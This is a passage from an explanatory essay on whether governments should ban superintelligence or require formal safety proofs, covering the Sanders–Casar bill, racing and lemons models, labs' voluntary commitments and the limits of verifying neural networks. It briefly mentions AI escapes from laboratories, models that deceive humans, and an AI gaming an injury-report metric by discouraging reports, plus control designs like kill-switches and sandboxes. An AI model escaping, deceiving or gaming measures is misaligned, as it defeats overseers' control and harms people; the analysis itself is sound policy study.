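A formal proof might help to produce that consensus, but the Statement doesn't require one. A good theory and years of experiments could persuade scientists without a proof, and they could reject a valid proof because they doubted its world model. Stuart Russell, who signed the Statement, said it was not a ban in the usual sense but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That fits the first condition, scientific consensus. The second, public support, goes further, because the public might refuse even a perfectly safe superintelligence,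 for instance if people didn't want machines to take their jobs. The Statement doesn't specify how to measure either consensus or public support.

### Miotti's argument for acting now

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. Waiting makes sense if the next accident will also be small enough to learn from. People could investigate and tighten security after the Hugging Face attack, but they might not be able to after losing control of a superintelligence.

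In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, compare making advanced AI safe to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs. Tests on a system too weak to escape may not show how a stronger one would behave. Similarly, if a proof relies on a wrong model of the world, people might discover the mistake only after the system had exploited it. A company that needs a proof to get a licence also has a strong financial reason to persuade assessors that its proof is good enough.

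Miotti still sees a role for safety evidence. *A Narrow Path*, a plan he wrote with colleagues in 2024, would prohibit superintelligence for at least 20 years while people built the institutions and the science to control it. It would license other powerful systems only if they had a valid safety justification.

The campaign has also reached Britain. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that a lawmaker there told colleagues superintelligent AI would be a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres". ControlAI says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans.

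### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced the most developed American version on 23 September 2026. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, lists among their reasons that summer's escapes from AI laboratories and the companies' failure to keep earlier promises to stop if their models became too dangerous.

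Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that match people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

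The newer wording is narrower but still hard to apply. Suppose a model beats an average person at 70 out of 100 tasks and the best expert at 30 of them. The model is a superintelligence if the standard is average people, but not if the standard is experts. The result also depends on who chooses the 100 tasks.

The bill would also ban systems well short of superintelligence. According to Reason, it lists six "precursor" characteristics and would make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of them. The first is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions or to help design weapons of mass destruction, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research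 to build smarter AI, so Reason seems right that, by their own account, the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories use now.

The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A Congress that disliked AI could therefore prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department.

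The department would monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law, whether intentionally or recklessly, could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

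Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Some people who want much stricter regulation also oppose it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, may be necessary. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, objects that the ban would be permanent and that the United States would impose it alone. The bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American ban would not depend on them.

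### A ban compared with a licence granted on proof

Under the bill, developers could seek approval for advanced systems below the level of superintelligence once the pause ended. A developer would need a charter, would have to submit its plans before development, and would need final approval before public deployment. The department would write the rules, so it could presumably demand a formal proof or accept test results. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent, and the sponsors' summaries include no exception for a developer that can show its system is safe.

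| Proposal | Who could permit a system | What evidence would count | Whether development could continue before approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Governments, once scientists broadly agree and the public strongly supports it | Whatever convinces scientists | Not for superintelligence |
| Sanders–Casar bill, superintelligence | Nobody, unless Congress changes the law | None | No |
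| Sanders–Casar bill, other advanced AI after the pause | The new department | A plan, then a review under the department's rules | Yes, for a chartered company whose system has no precursor characteristic |
| Future of Life Institute standards, Tier 3 | National authorities | A safety and security plan, then formal verification of four properties | Yes, once authorities approve the plan |

As long as nobody can produce the required proof, a licensing rule keeps a system off the market just as a ban does. Once a developer has a proof, it could apply for approval under a licensing rule and perhaps challenge a refusal in court. Under the Statement, it would have to wait for scientists and the public to agree, and under the Sanders–Casar bill it would have to persuade Congress to repeal the ban. A licensing rule is therefore more likely than a ban to let through a dangerous system with a flawed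 proof, but less likely to keep out a safe one.

They also differ in what researchers may do in the meantime. A developer in the Institute's third tier could train a network under an approved plan and study why its proof had failed. The Sanders–Casar bill could make it a crime to possess a model that deceives people, and researchers may need such models to learn how to detect deception. The bill could also stop work on the proofs themselves, because an AI system that could rewrite neural networks as verified programs, as Tegmark and Omohundro want, would probably count as automating AI research.

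Casar's next bill may focus on that ability. In an interview released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" in the new Congress against recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI, and said it might attract Republican support. A narrow ban would affect fewer products than the September bill, but without an exception for safety research, it could still prohibit the systems most able to produce the proofs.

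## Would developers adopt safety proofs without being required to?

Companies are racing to build AGI, and Tegmark and Omohundro want to make proofs compulsory because they see little sign that ordinary regulation can withstand the competitive pressure. If developers would supply proofs anyway, a mandate would add little. Besides the harm to outsiders that underlies the argument for liability, there are two economic reasons to doubt that they would: a careful developer may lose the race, and customers may not pay for safety they can't see.

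### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the standard simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

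A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where the "enmity" e measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 1, the team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams don't know how capable either of them is, with µ = 1 and e = 1. If both choose complete safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and there is no disaster. If one team cuts its safety to 0.8, its chance of winning rises to 68%. One in five of its wins would end in disaster, but its chance of building a successful AI would still rise from 50% to 54%. The other team has the same incentive, so complete safety doesn't last.

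To find where the cutting stops, suppose both teams have reached the same safety level s and one considers a further small cut of ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the gain is εes/µ. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/2. The gain and the cost balance at

s = µ/2e, so P(disaster) = 1 − µ/2e,

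as long as µ is less than 2e. Above that, both teams choose complete safety.

With two teams and µ = e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team has a 25% chance of building a successful AI, half the chance it would have if both stayed safe. A binding rule would therefore make both teams better off, and they should welcome it. More competitors raise the chance of disaster, which reaches 80% with five teams. Less enmity lowers it, and at e = 0.5 the two teams take no risks. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can also raise the risk. In the first example, the chance of disaster rises to two in three if each team knows its own capability, or if both teams know both capabilities.

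Much depends on who would suffer from a disaster. In the model in *To regulate or not* (2019), safe teams use more resources and move more slowly, but an unsafe team risks losing only its own gains, which gives it some reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a catastrophe that strikes every competitor, and concludes that rivals will deploy early however large it would be. For example, if a company expects a rival to deploy an equally dangerous system next month, it faces the same catastrophe whether or not it goes first, so only the prize for being first affects its decision.

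Restraint makes more sense if the rival might wait too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and whenever the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, the leader waits for safety research to catch up, purely out of self-interest. At risk levels in between, either racing or waiting can sustain itself.

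So self-interest can produce caution without a law, but perhaps not much of it. Suppose racing would increase both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety research moves half as fast as the firms can. Keeping pace with safety research would reduce their profit growth by ten percentage points a year. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms consider their own lost profits but not other people's losses, they would gain from slowing down only if racing carried a risk of disaster of roughly 10% a year or more.

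Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion from the 2013 model about information: they find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built. The difference seems to come from timing. In the 2013 model, teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only makes them more reckless. When firms can see a rival speed up and can respond to it, they can keep each other in check.

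Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to show what one company can achieve alone. In the scenario, three laboratories take 18 months to race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a rule holds all three to the same lower share of computing power for research, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts that share, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets much less of the benefit.

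Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a strength of competition that would make the laboratories race. The figures are therefore not a forecast. The rule in the model also limits research, whereas a proof requirement that applied only at deployment would leave laboratories free to race internally.

### Customers who cannot see safety

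Even a company with no rivals close behind might find safety unprofitable. *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, describes a used-car market in which sellers know whether a car is good but buyers don't. Buyers therefore offer the price of an average car. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on sale gets worse and buyers lower their offers further.

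The computer scientist Ross Anderson applied this to software in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001). Every vendor claims its product is secure, and customers who can't check the claim have no reason to pay more for it. He added that where the first successful product tends to dominate a market, a company acts rationally by shipping early and fixing security later, so the race and the customers' ignorance reinforce each other.

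Suppose half the AI agents on sale are safe. A customer would pay $100,000 for a safe agent, which costs $80,000 to supply, and $40,000 for an unsafe one, which costs $30,000. A customer who can't tell them apart will offer at most $70,000. Suppliers of safe agents would lose $10,000 on each sale at that price, so they leave the market. Once customers realise this, they offer only $40,000. Nobody buys a safe agent, even though customers value one at $20,000 more than it costs to supply.

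A checkable proof is close to an ideal remedy for this. Customers can run a proof checker themselves, whereas a warranty depends on the company's finances and a certificate depends on the certifier's reliability. With a proof, the safe supplier could charge up to $100,000, and would gain by supplying one as long as it cost less than $20,000 per sale. Other suppliers might have to follow. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed separately in 1981 that when sellers can prove their quality at no cost, customers become suspicious of those who don't. Once the best sellers have proved their quality, customers assume that the rest are worse, so the next best have a reason to prove theirs too. If the AI market worked like this, a mandate would be unnecessary.

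But customers would have to understand what the proof covers. One supplier might prove that its agent never reads forbidden memory, and another that its agent never moves a customer's money without permission. Both could advertise their products as "proven safe". Customers who can't read a formal specification couldn't tell a demanding one from a trivial one, which is Akerlof's problem again. Published standard specifications would help, much as standard crash tests help people who know nothing about car design.

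Customers also pay mainly for their own protection. A bank might pay a lot for proof that an agent won't leak its accounts, but it gains almost nothing from proof that the same model won't help a stranger make a virus, however easy that proof is to check. Proofs that customers can check would therefore lead the market to reward protecting customers, but the catastrophes that worry Tegmark and Omohundro would fall mostly on other people.

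### What if proofs cost very little?

Safety researchers call the extra cost and delay of making a system safe the "safety tax" or "alignment tax". In the racing model, the danger depends on the size of this tax. If complete safety takes τ points off a team's score instead of one, the same calculation gives s = µ/2eτ. With µ = e = 1, a tax of 0.75 reduces the chance of disaster from a half to a third, and at 0.5 or below both teams choose complete safety. A race could therefore become safe even if proofs still carried some tax, provided it was small enough.

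Supporters of proof think they could be. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems with guarantees could remain competitive with systems that have none. One reason to expect this is that developers could share much of the work. A world model of road traffic or a formal definition of unauthorised access is useful for many systems. If the shared parts cost F, each further proof costs v and N systems use them, the cost per system is

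F/N + v.

If the fixed cost F is $1 billion and the per-system cost v is $10 million, a developer with five systems would pay $210 million for each. If the industry shared the fixed cost across a hundred systems, each would cost $20 million. But every developer would prefer that somebody else pay the $1 billion. This is a good argument for public funding or an industry consortium, either of which could pay for the shared parts without compelling anyone to use them.

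Tegmark and Omohundro add that proof-carrying code needn't run slowly, since today's servers already support efficient ways of running it in parallel. Ordinary software provides some evidence for this. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization* (2024), by Chakarov and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, describes how they replaced the program that decides whether to allow each request to Amazon's cloud, which handles about a billion requests a second. They proved that the new program meets its specification, and it ran three times as fast as the old one. Some of the speedup came from a better design, but the proof let engineers optimise the code without fear of changing its decisions. This is still a long way from matching a neural network's performance with a verified program, which nobody has done for a large language model.

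If verified systems work as well as others, cost little more and let customers see that they are safe, companies should adopt them for profit. Persuasive claims about low cost therefore weaken the case for a mandate. The remaining arguments for one are that switching is costly and that a few developers would still refuse.

Switching to verified systems could set a developer back a lot, even if the systems are cheap to run. Amazon's new program took four years to build. An AI developer that stopped to rebuild its products for that long might have no customers when it finished. A common deadline would let every developer switch without falling behind its competitors. The deadline might be needed only once, since a developer that had already rebuilt its systems would have little reason to return to unverified ones.

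Developers that refuse to adopt proofs matter because one dangerous system may be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose each of ten developers has a 1% chance per year of causing one, and nine adopt proofs that eliminate their risk. The total risk falls from nearly 10% a year to 1%, which is still a million times Stuart Russell's proposed limit. The holdout may also be the most careless of the ten. Cheap proofs make a mandate less necessary, but they also weaken the objections to it, because it would cost the other nine almost nothing.

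### Verified software without a mandate

Parts of the software industry already use proofs voluntarily. Amazon verified its authorization program without any legal duty to do so. Firefox and Chrome have for years used cryptographic code that researchers proved correct. In October 2025 the messaging service Signal announced an addition to its encryption that protects conversations against future quantum computers. Its engineers automatically translate the program into a proof language and recheck the proofs whenever they change the code, which blocks any change that breaks a proof.

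Smart contracts are another natural market for proofs, because a bug can let a thief take money immediately and the transaction may be irreversible. Before Ethereum opened a contract in 2020 to hold its users' deposits, the company Runtime Verification proved properties of the compiled code. Tegmark and Omohundro reported that efforts to verify Ethereum more widely had made significant progress by 2023 but were incomplete. Investors expect the market to grow as AI makes proofs cheaper to write. Harmonic, a start-up whose AI writes machine-checked mathematics, raised $120 million in November 2025, though this is only weak evidence of customer demand.

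In all these cases the software's owner would lose money or users if it failed, and engineers could state precisely what it should do. Neither condition holds for most of the harms that a proof requirement is meant to prevent. An AI company may well pay for a proof that its server keeps intruders out, because that protects its own property, but the proof would not show how the model on that server will behave.

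Amazon sells a product that comes closer to a proof about conduct. Since August 2025 its cloud customers have been able to check a chatbot's answers against a written policy, such as an airline's rules on refunds. A language model translates the policy and the answer into logic, and an automated reasoning program checks whether they are consistent. Amazon advertises accuracy of up to 99%. The logical step is exact, but the translation can contain errors. Companies buy the product because a wrong promise about a refund costs them money. There is no similar market for proof that a chatbot won't help someone attack a third party.

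### What developers did with their voluntary commitments

No leading developer is known to have promised a formal proof of how its models will behave, so the record of weaker promises has to serve as a guide. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if it couldn't build those safeguards in time.

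In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter safeguards, including programs called classifiers that block requests and answers related to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop these, and reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original announcement. Eleven other companies have now done so, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

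In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, keeping its existing safeguards but dropping the implied commitment to pause. Stronger safeguards, such as security good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model, became recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic will now adopt such measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead. In the policy, Anthropic blames a "collective action problem", meaning that the overall risk depends on several developers and no single one can control it.

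Anthropic's old policy required something like an informal safety proof. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model to an acceptable level. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its newest model had not reached that threshold, but admitted that it was becoming difficult to be confident of this. Two weeks later, the new policy removed the threshold. Anthropic now recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" about safety at a higher threshold, but it no longer commits to doing so unilaterally. It does commit to publishing regular risk reports, which may contain some of the same analysis.

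Anthropic's old policy had a footnote that allowed weaker safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection, so the company didn't simply abandon a firm promise when it became hard to keep. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. On balance they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it wouldn't keep, but they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse. Like any company, Anthropic is free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and it added a statement saying so in April.

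In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust the requirements in its safety framework if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The framework remains in force, and OpenAI says it includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

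Evidence on the rest of the industry is thinner. In July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that the index found reversals on earlier "red lines". Anthropic came first in five of the six categories. The Institute campaigns for regulation, so it has an interest in the result. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, 2026), published the same week, describes a third-party review, possibly the same one, which found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

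People inside these companies describe a situation much like the one in the racing model. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow everyone down together.

In September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a new voluntary commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to give outside evaluators continuing access to the company, similar to an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But Amodei did not promise to limit the rate of progress unilaterally, which he thinks requires government support and coordination between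 companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no penalties. Gan argues that it won't slow the race because each company still gains as much from going faster. Commercial pressure isn't the only influence on developers, though. By mid-September OpenAI had said it would put off its stock-market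 listing this year while it continued its safety efforts, according to ABC News. But at the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu.

Developers have mostly kept the safety measures they could maintain without competitors doing the same, such as classifiers, reports and access for evaluators. They have avoided or weakened promises that might make them stop while a competitor carried on. By that pattern, they would probably adopt a proof about a model's conduct if it took a week to produce, but not if it delayed a release by a year. On present evidence it would take much longer than a week, which supports the advocates' premise that developers wouldn't wait for one voluntarily.

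Anthropic cited competition, but it also said that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. A law could make every developer wait for better evidence, but developers would still have to work out how to produce it.

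## Could general-purpose AI meet a proof requirement, or would the rule be a ban?

If the Future of Life Institute's standards of February 2025 became law now, companies would have to withdraw every leading AI agent. The strongest public models in December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, are general and more capable than o3, which the Institute already counted as expert. Whether they are autonomous depends on how people run them. But METR reported in November that public models could complete, about half the time, tasks (mostly in software) that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. An agent that does such work unsupervised belongs in Tier 3.

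Some agents might even fall in Tier 4, which is banned. The limit on training, 10²⁷ operations, is simple to apply if developers disclose how many they used. The limit on use, 10²⁰ operations a second, is harder to apply. Reaching it would take roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. One copy of a model needs far fewer, but all the copies of a popular model together may need more, and the standards don't specify whether to count one copy or all of them.

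Tier 3 requires formal verification of four properties, including a kill-switch and robustness to malicious use. None of the three companies has published such a proof for its agents. To produce one, a developer would have to solve three separate problems: formally defining harm, modeling the world in which the agent acts, and proving something about a very large neural network.

### Stating what counts as harm

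Suppose the law requires that a chatbot never give harmful advice. The same advice about a painkiller can be sensible for one patient and dangerous for another with kidney disease, so the specification has to refer to facts about the person and what happens afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a rule that the chatbot must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. That removes the need to predict the outcome, but it requires a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree in borderline cases about whether anyone was harmed.

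A developer could use something measurable in place of harm, such as the number of injuries users report. But under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop being useful once somebody tries to optimise it. An AI system could meet a target for reported injuries by discouraging people from reporting them. The specification has to be more exact for more capable systems.

One answer is to specify the behaviour of a whole product instead of each part. Engineers can write a rule for how close a car may come to an obstacle, even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (early 2025) that developers don't have to formalise everything people value, because they can list the states a system must avoid. For a power grid, these could be voltages and frequencies outside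 a safe range.

This works well where the list of bad states is short. Ammann accepts that it doesn't work for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. That is a large concession for a proof requirement, since the leading agents take instructions in natural language and often produce it too. Of the four Tier 3 properties, the kill-switch and much of cybersecurity look possible to specify. Robustness to malicious use is hard to specify for the same reason that harmful advice is.

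### Modelling an open world

Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is mainly about the gap between a proof and the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had formally checked the design of its landing computer, but their proof did not cover the parachute, the weather or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from 50% to 40%.

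Dickson adds that even a perfect theory of the world would need data on the world's starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping a cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the map filled 1.4 petabytes. He concludes that developers might at best get guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods.

A bound in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues shows how much the length of the period matters. Suppose a developer proves that a system will meet its specification for n steps if the world model is right. Suppose also that, at each step, the chance of the model going wrong for the first time is at most ε. The model gets through one step with probability at least 1 − ε, two steps with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on. Therefore

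P(safe for n steps) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, the system is safe for a thousand steps with probability at least 99.9%, but for a million steps the guarantee falls to about 37%. The true probability may be higher, because a mistake in the model doesn't always lead to harm.

An agent that acts every ten seconds takes a million steps in about 116 days, and 10,000 copies of it together take a million steps in 17 minutes. To guarantee a 99.9% chance that all the copies stay safe for a year, the developer would need an ε of about three in a hundred trillion. Testing could not establish an ε that small, because n error-free trials support a limit of only about 3/n. The developer would have to watch the world model predict correctly for about 95 trillion steps, which would take all 10,000 copies about 3,000 years.

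Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and shutting it down unless somebody verifies it again. Renewal alone doesn't improve the overall probability of safety, because a thousand periods at 99.9% each still give about 37%. Renewal helps if the developer uses each period to find and correct mistakes in the world model, so that ε falls.

Ammann describes a design that makes each prediction easier. A powerful AI controller runs the system while a simpler, trusted controller stands by. Before each action, a check confirms that the simpler controller could still bring the system back to safety. The world model has to be accurate for only the next couple of steps, so ε should be much smaller, although the number of steps stays the same. The design also needs a safe state to return to, such as a drone being on the ground. If an agent has already emailed medical records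 to a stranger, there is no such state, because no backup controller can retrieve them.

Ammann's main answer to Dickson is that a model can be vague and still be true. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees doesn't need to specify the exact temperature or every detail of the starting state. Dickson had argued that predicting a virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann replies that a virus can't infect anyone unless one of its proteins gets it into a human cell, so researchers could model each viral protein against each protein on the cell's surface. If no pair lets the virus in, the virus is safe. The test would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the full system she has in mind is beyond current abilities.

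The same method can prove much less when the model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing each person by a set of possible behaviours and requiring the system to be safe whichever of these behaviours occurs. If the set includes everything a person might do after reading a message, almost no message is provably safe, because somebody might react to it violently. A smaller set may leave out what a real person does. A commenter on Ammann's essay asked how anyone could build a sound model of this kind for human psychology, and there is no good answer yet.

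Dalrymple and colleagues also argue more generally that any AI system able to carry out a complicated plan against humanity must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. That is plausible, but the knowledge might exist only inside a neural network that nobody can read. They add that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a formal model to an unstated one, but it doesn't help a developer produce the proof it needs before it can sell a system.

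Agustin Martinez Suñe objected that Dickson had misdescribed the approach, which does not depend on a 0% failure rate and allows specifications that include probabilities. He is right about the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, but a law that accepted such probabilities would be closer to a risk ceiling than to the Institute's Tier 3.

### Proving something about a large network

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, argued that the weights of even a small language model are "completely intractable to reason about". The difficulty can be seen in a simple kind of network, where each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Each unit is therefore either on or off. For any one pattern of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula that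 is easy to analyse, but a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ such patterns.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved properties of neural networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 units that could be on or off, giving up to 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, but the program could rule out most of them without checking each one. A large language model has millions of units, uses more complicated operations, and repeats the whole calculation for every word it writes.

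Faster methods track the range of values each unit can take. Suppose two units each pass on the same number x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks each range separately can show only that it lies between −1 and 1. Errors like this build up from layer to layer until the calculated range is too wide to prove anything. Better methods also track some of the links between units, but they need more computation.

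Rounding can also undermine a proof. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different answers. Hatfield-Dodds warned that a proof that treats a network's numbers as exact may not apply to the network that actually runs.

The advocates mostly agree with him. In the discussion under Ammann's essay, Omohundro recommended range-tracking methods for simple networks but doubted that they would be practical for language models. Ammann adds that guaranteed safe AI isn't meant to provide guarantees about large models. If a legislature demanded such guarantees, neither the critics nor the advocates would expect developers to produce them.

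### Rice's theorem

Some writers argue that the problem is one of principle, not just size. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that complete control of AGI is unattainable, partly because of limits on what can be computed. The limit most relevant to a proof requirement is a theorem that the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

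For example, no procedure can always tell whether a program will delete a user's files. Given any program P, we can write a second program that runs P in a sealed environment and deletes the files if P stops. A procedure that could always tell whether the second program deletes the files could also tell whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

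Omohundro's reply about the halting problem works here too. The theorem doesn't prevent proofs about particular programs designed to be verifiable, for instance with a fixed limit on how many times each loop can run. A verifier can also report "proved" or "not proved" instead of "safe" or "unsafe". It then never has to approve a dangerous program, although it will reject some safe ones.

Haider's definition of complete control includes being able to predict everything an AI system does, but a proof of safety doesn't require this. For example, a programmer can prove that a chess program makes only legal moves without being able to predict which moves it will make.

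Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a neural network that reads a limited amount of text and produces one answer. If the network reads 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, and in principle somebody could check them all. The theorem becomes relevant when the network runs as an agent that can write and execute its own programs, since a proof about the agent's behaviour would have to cover any program it might write. The practical remedy is to run those programs in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that restricts what they can reach. Engineers can then prove that the sandbox works without proving anything about the programs.

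### What became of the 2023 forecast

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to remove many of these difficulties. In 2023 they forecast that AI might soon prove properties of programs far faster and better than people could, and they hoped automated tools would extract readable algorithms from neural networks. They were largely right about proofs, but their hope for extracting algorithms has not been met so far.

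AI systems have become much better at finding mathematical proofs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that by August 2025 one system, Seed-Prover, had proved 78.1% of a set of past olympiad problems and more than half of PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. But people had already written an exact formal statement of each problem, and nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for an agent to be safe.

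Software is a closer test. Bursuc and colleagues gave AI models formal specifications and asked them to write programs and prove that the programs met them. One task was to write a program that adds two binary numbers and prove that its result equals their sum. Tegmark's figures of 82% for Dafny and 27% for Lean come from this benchmark, and the success rate in a version of Rust with a built-in verifier was 44%. Dafny and the Rust verifier fill in many steps of a proof automatically, whereas Lean leaves more of the work to the model. The tasks also differed somewhat between languages. *AlgoVeri*, a later benchmark, used the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved only 40.3% of them in Dafny.

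The Lean figure is already out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, a thesis that Tegmark supervised, Yao (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95% of 423 Lean specifications from the same benchmark. Part of the gain came from giving the model more chances. Yao allowed it up to 50 calls and a tool for searching Lean's mathematical library, while Bursuc and colleagues had allowed five attempts on most tasks. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that by October, agents without special tools were solving 93 to 100 of 100 proof tasks from real Lean projects.

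Whole programs remain harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on writing and verifying 43 software projects, each with several connected modules. The best agent fully solved 27 but could not prove any specification in the hardest. Agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building up the library of shared results they needed. This weakness may not last, given how fast the other scores have risen.

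Extracting algorithms from neural networks has been much less successful. Tegmark and Liu did it for a network that adds binary numbers, but nobody is known to have turned a large language model into a readable program that does the same job. Probes like those Seth and Sankarapu describe give partial insight and may detect when a model is deceiving its users, but they don't produce a program that anyone could verify.

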